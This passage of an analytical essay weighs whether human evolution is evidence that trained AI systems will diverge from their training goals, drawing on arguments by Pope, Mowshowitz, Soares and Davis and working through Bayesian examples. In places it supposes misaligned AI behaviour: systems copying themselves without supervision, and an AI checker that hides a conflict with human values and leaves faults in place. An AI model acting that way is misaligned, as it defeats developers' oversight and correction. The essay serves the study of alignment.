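Even a correct reading of a system's drives could go out of date. Bensinger expects a capable AI to have a mess of partly conflicting drives that happened to produce good behaviour. He thinks whatever restrains these drives will fail in some case that matters as the AI reflects, improves itself and finds new options. In response, MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that present work is insufficient, even with help from AI systems and the extra time that better control might provide. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition.

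Reflection is easier to test than a takeover, at least in part. Developers can have many separate copies of a system think about its values for a long time and see whether they reach similar conclusions. If most drift towards the same unwelcome goal, developers can retrain the system before release. Nothing in human evolution could simulate early societies and revise people's instincts before they invented contraception. But the test covers only what the system knows at the time, and later discoveries might change its conclusions. A very capable system may also reason with concepts that the people reading its thoughts can't follow.

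Successor systems raise a further problem, because the original developers may not be the ones selecting them. Boudry and Friederich describe two ways domestication could end. AI systems could start to copy themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and blind natural selection would then favour the ones that spread best. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. Alternatively, intelligent systems could plan their own development. That selection would not be blind, but the systems would apply their own criterion, so any divergence in their motivations could also shape the next generation.

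Christiano's hope that friendly humans could keep a breeding programme on course is a hope about such chains. Suppose that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring a serious wrong motivation that then persists. Without checks, a line of ten successors has a 35 per cent chance of avoiding any such fault. If the previous system and its human colleagues find and fix 80 per cent of these faults at each step, the chance rises to 82 per cent. If their success rate starts at 80 per cent but falls by ten points with each generation until it reaches zero, the chance is about 51 per cent.

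Bensinger is pessimistic about AI checkers because he thinks an AI too weak to notice that its own preferences conflict with human flourishing is probably also too weak to do alignment research. This inference is uncertain, since a system can be good at finding faults in others without having examined its own values. A system that has noticed such a conflict but says nothing would be more worrying, because developers would depend on it to find faults that it might prefer to leave in place.

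## Does the analogy still count as evidence once the mechanisms are known?

Someone who knew nothing about neural networks might reasonably guess from human history that AI systems will diverge from the criterion they were trained on. Researchers now know a good deal about how training works, and Quintin Pope argues that the analogy adds nothing to this knowledge.

Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind what happened to humans, and that mechanism does not apply to AI development, we have no reason to cite evolution in forecasts about AI, even as an illustration. He makes this argument about the sharp left turn, a scenario in which AI systems suddenly become capable in many areas at once while the methods that kept them aligned stop working. He then applies the same reasoning to motivations. In his view, evolution's two levels, a genome and a brain that learns, made it easy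 to predict that human values would not match fitness.

He illustrates this with engineers who want to build very reliable cars. Their prototypes can't yet carry as much as one strong person can, and none has caught fire. Someone warns that more powerful versions will tend to explode, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can avoid that fault by not using landmines, and EVO-Inc.'s explosions give them no evidence about their own cars.

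Applying the lesson anyway could do harm. In an ordinary car, a crash can ignite the fuel tank. Engineers who relied on EVO-Inc.'s crash data might put armour between the driver and the wheels to stop flying fragments, leaving the fuel tank as dangerous as before.

### Do both conditions hold?

We understand some human outcomes much better than others. The appeal of sucralose is easy to explain, but nobody knows how much wages, schooling, status and culture each contribute to small families. Jan Kulveit rejects Pope's conclusion about human abilities because he thinks nobody understands the rise of culture well enough to satisfy the first condition.

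The second condition holds for the two levels, which are mostly absent from AI training. Gradient descent also works on a network's internals, and Pope has argued that such a method controls a system better than one that uses only results, even if the person using it doesn't understand the system. But the CoinRun agents had no second level either, and they still ran to the end wall instead of the coin. Evolution and AI training may therefore share another mechanism, in which whatever accompanied the criterion gains strength along with it.

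Pope accepts that AI development would resemble human culture more closely if AI systems repeatedly refined the data that they or their successors train on, and that the resulting feedback could move them away from human values. He considers this riskier than AI systems doing AI research, but still manageable. He argues that training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations, though he is less sure about the effects over many rounds.

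### Would the same standard rule out too much?

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard would rule out most reasoning from past cases. People often forecast by asking how similar cases turned out, and Pope's standard would discard every case whose mechanism we understand and cannot apply directly to AI. Mowshowitz adds that Pope himself often cites parallels between humans and AI systems as a reason to expect good outcomes. He would learn something even from a company that put landmines on its cars, because if it had still dominated the market, he would have less trust in companies to avoid obvious dangers.

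Pope answered that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other. For example, he can't learn about North Korea's nuclear programme from the dust on his pillow. To learn about AI from evolution, he would build a causal model of each, use human history to revise the evolution model, and carry over to the AI model only the revisions to variables that appear in both. This is an informal version of what a selection diagram does. When Pope tried this method, he got only obvious lessons, such as that more optimization brings more progress.

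One of his examples is the hypothesis that systems trained by reinforcement learning simply do what they learned to do, which he considers roughly but not entirely true. The hypothesis predicts few problems for AI development, and in the case of evolution it predicts that modern people will behave very differently from their ancestors because they learn from different experiences. That difference in behavior is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

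Bayes' rule makes the disagreement exact. Let g be the claim that optimization has some general tendency that would also affect AI systems, and let h be what happened to humans:

$$\frac{P(g\mid h)}{P(\text{not } g\mid h)} = \frac{P(g)}{P(\text{not } g)}\times\frac{P(h\mid g)}{P(h\mid \text{not } g)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly human history supports g. Pope thinks his opponents believe h was very unlikely without such a tendency, which would make the fraction large. He thinks evolution's peculiar structure would have produced h with or without it, so the fraction is about 1 and the odds don't change.

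Mowshowitz imagines a history in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their fitness. He argues that it would seem crazy to draw no conclusion about AI from that history, so what actually happened must be evidence too. Pope replies that such a world is close to impossible.

Both can be right, because the less likely a reassuring outcome was, the less we learn from its absence. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent chance that AI systems turn out aligned, and would have raised it to 90 per cent had we seen the reassuring outcome. If that outcome had a 30 per cent chance, its absence lowers our estimate to (0.5 − 0.3 × 0.9)/0.7, or 33 per cent. If it had a 1 per cent chance, our estimate falls only to 49.6 per cent. Mowshowitz later agreed that if evolution's path was close to inevitable, people should discuss the mechanisms that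 made it so, though he thinks most people would not find those mechanisms obvious without the example.

### An aid to noticing

Some people keep the analogy without treating it as evidence. Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, expects AI systems to care in odd and specific ways about things that were correlated with the training signal. He compares this to people liking ice cream when it is frozen but not when it is melted.

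The commenter 1a3orn asked why people keep using this example, when we like ice cream because we ate it and found it rewarding. Another commenter agreed that the direct inference, that AI systems will diverge from their criterion because humans diverged from theirs, is weak by itself. But this commenter also saw the analogy as an aid to thought that helps people notice features of AI training that could produce unwanted goals. People can then examine those features directly, without referring to evolution.

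Pope's conditional rules out even illustrations, but it is a weak objection to this use, because a hint can help even when the two processes share no mechanism. For example, someone thinking about evolution might ask how fully a reward specifies what developers want. A commenter on Byrnes's *Sharp left turn discourse* notes that developers can train a model on an explicit description of how it should behave, whereas the imaginary engineer in Byrnes's savannah story gave humans only crude and inconsistent desires for things like food and comfort. The question is worth asking even though the answer for AI differs from the answer for humans.

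However, hints from a case that ended badly are likely to be one-sided. They lead people to look more for dangers than for safeguards that evolution lacked, such as tests before release. Anyone who uses the analogy only for hints also has to leave it out of the final estimate, which should depend on what they find in AI training.

### What partial knowledge leaves

One piece of information screens off another if the second adds nothing once we know the first. The essay *the evolution argument sucks* gives an example close to this. It would be absurd to infer that the Russo-Ukrainian war has caused fewer than a million casualties just because most wars do. Almost any direct evidence about that war, however uncertain, outweighs what we know about wars in general.

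With a complete account of how training forms an AI system's motivations, human history would have nothing to add:

$$P(d\mid m, h) = P(d\mid m)$$

Here d is divergence in the AI system, m is the complete account, and h is again what happened to humans. If we know only part of m, human history can still inform our guesses about the rest.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that divergence has a probability of 0.9 if AI training shares the pathway that led humans away from fitness, and 0.3 if it does not. If s is the probability that it shares the pathway, then:

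$$P(d) = 0.9\,s + 0.3\,(1-s)$$

When s is 0.8, the total is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78. If research into the mechanisms lowers s to 0.2, the total falls to 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42. If we were sure that AI training did not share the pathway, the total would be 0.3, a figure that has to come from evidence about AI. The possibility of a shared pathway adds 0.48 to the estimate before the research and 0.12 after it.

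The 0.9 could also change. If developers corrected systems so well that a shared pathway led to divergence only 40 per cent of the time, the total would be 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38, even with s at 0.8. In this example, good correction lowers the estimate slightly more than strong evidence that the pathway is absent.

People disagree about how much researchers already know. In the discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, 1a3orn grants that evolution is a better guide to neural networks than a car or a rock would be, but thinks a fairly small amount of knowledge about the networks screens off the analogy. A defender of the analogy replies that enough detail would screen it off, but that it is very unclear whether researchers have that much. Whether they do probably depends on the question. Developers can measure how often current models hack their rewards. They know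 far less about what a future system would want after long reflection, but they also know less about whether such a system would share the human pathway.

### One case, and who chose it

The analogy appeals partly because humans seem to be the only example of general intelligence. A commenter on Soares's essay defended the analogy on this ground, since gradient descent had not yet produced human-level minds. This defence weakens as AI systems become more general, because they are further examples. A commenter on *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, counts the learning of a baby's brain as another example.

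Laplace's rule of succession roughly measures how much one case can tell us about a frequency. It starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely. After one divergence in one trial, it puts the chance of divergence in the next trial at (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two-thirds. A second trial without divergence would bring that back to one half. The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of divergence, which is doubtful for processes as different as evolution and AI training.

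How people chose the case also matters. Suppose they could compare AI training with five processes, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of looking alarming even if AI training were safe. The chance that at least one looked alarming would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Someone searching for an alarming comparison would usually find one, so finding one would be very weak evidence of danger. Defenders of the analogy can answer that they chose humans for their intelligence, not for how they turned out. This is a good answer if they would also have cited humans had humans pursued fitness, as Mowshowitz's thought experiment implies he would.

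### What else has the analogy predicted?

If evolution were a good model of AI training, it should also help with ordinary questions about neural networks. 1a3orn complains that it can't even distinguish Adam from AdamW, two common variants of gradient descent. In reply, a commenter lists parallels between the two processes, including these:

| In neural networks | In evolution |
|---|---|
| A network can fit its training examples too closely and do badly on others | A species can adapt to one niche and do badly elsewhere |
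| A network that trains on a new task often loses abilities it needed for an old one | A species in a new environment often loses structures it no longer uses |
| Specially designed inputs can make most networks fail | Certain chemicals can poison or sterilise most organisms |
| Training against such inputs makes a network more robust but generally worse overall | Resistant bacteria survive antibiotics but lose out to normal bacteria when there are none |
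| There is usually a broad range of good learning rates | There is usually a broad range of good mutation rates |

1a3orn objects that parallels are easy to find after the fact, and that a useful model should predict something new. For instance, developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, and 1a3orn knew of nothing similar in evolution. One reply was that complex organisms generally have lower mutation rates per letter of DNA. It argued that a clever person could therefore have predicted that the learning rate should fall as a network becomes more complex, but this parallel was also found after the fact.

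1a3orn considered the brain a better guide than evolution. The brain inspired convolutional networks, which process images, and researchers have linked the hippocampus to experience replay, in which a system learns again from stored experiences. 1a3orn knew of no comparable advance inspired by evolution. A defender of the evolution analogy replied that this test favours the brain, because researchers can publish a new network design but not a general fact that everyone already knows.

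1a3orn also argues that evolution gives people the wrong idea of what counts as a simple solution. A small mutation can have effects that unfold through millions of successive steps, as proteins fold and a brain develops, and selection can favour it if those steps use little energy. A network, however, has to compute each output in relatively few successive steps. On this view, the analogy encouraged researchers to look inside networks for mesa-optimizers that training is unlikely to produce.

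The prediction most relevant to misalignment is that systems will learn correlates of their reward that stop matching it outside training. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019, and the CoinRun agents showed it in 2021. The prediction came before the result, but Hubinger and colleagues had reasons for it that did not depend on evolution, so the result supports those reasons at least as much as the analogy. The parallels in the table concern performance and do not help predict a system's goals.

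### Davis's dialogue

Davis (2024) presents the two sides through a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir promises empirical evidence that alignment will fail, and Simplicia is dismayed to hear that he means human evolution. Doomimir argues that evolution refutes the idea that training on a reward produces a system that pursues that reward. He adds that selective breeding can also have unintended results. Insects selected for small populations evolved to eat larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive.

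Simplicia agrees with all of this, but thinks the failures surprised only breeders who hadn't thought carefully about what they were selecting. Bullying is a simple way for a hen to lay more eggs than her neighbours. The goals a system learns depend on the criterion and the details of training, so she thinks developers can learn to predict the result and choose their methods accordingly.

The hen case suggests that understanding a mechanism can make a past case more useful. Once we know why the hens became bullies, we can expect similar trouble wherever a process compares individuals that can interfere with one another. Developers create that situation when they reward agents for beating others in a shared environment, but not when they score each agent separately. Pope's conditional allows this inference because the mechanism applies to some AI training.

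Simplicia's main reason for optimism is that developers can supervise training closely. Accidents of the ancestral environment strongly influenced human drives because natural selection responds only to which genes spread, but billions of training examples leave much less room for strange drives. She mentions a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers looked inside and found it had learned a modular addition algorithm.

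Doomimir replies that success on one task with one training method doesn't generalise to every other task and method. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models seem good to people, so he isn't surprised that the models seem good. He says early humans would have seemed to be good at maximising fitness.

Simplicia thinks aliens who studied early humans could have predicted that their civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could have, but says they would also predict that language models will care about things he can't translate into human language. If both are right, studying a system carefully enough can reveal in advance that it will care about things other than what it was optimised for. Evidence about AI would then have to come from studying AI systems, and the two would disagree mainly about whether people can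 study them well enough.

They also disagree about how precise a system's goals need to be. Doomimir supposes that survival requires 100 bits of precision, which a random goal would have about one chance in 10³⁰ of meeting. He thinks current methods might supply a few of those bits. Simplicia suspects that approximately correct goals could preserve much of what people value. Human evolution can't settle the disagreement, because nobody was trying to give early humans a particular goal.
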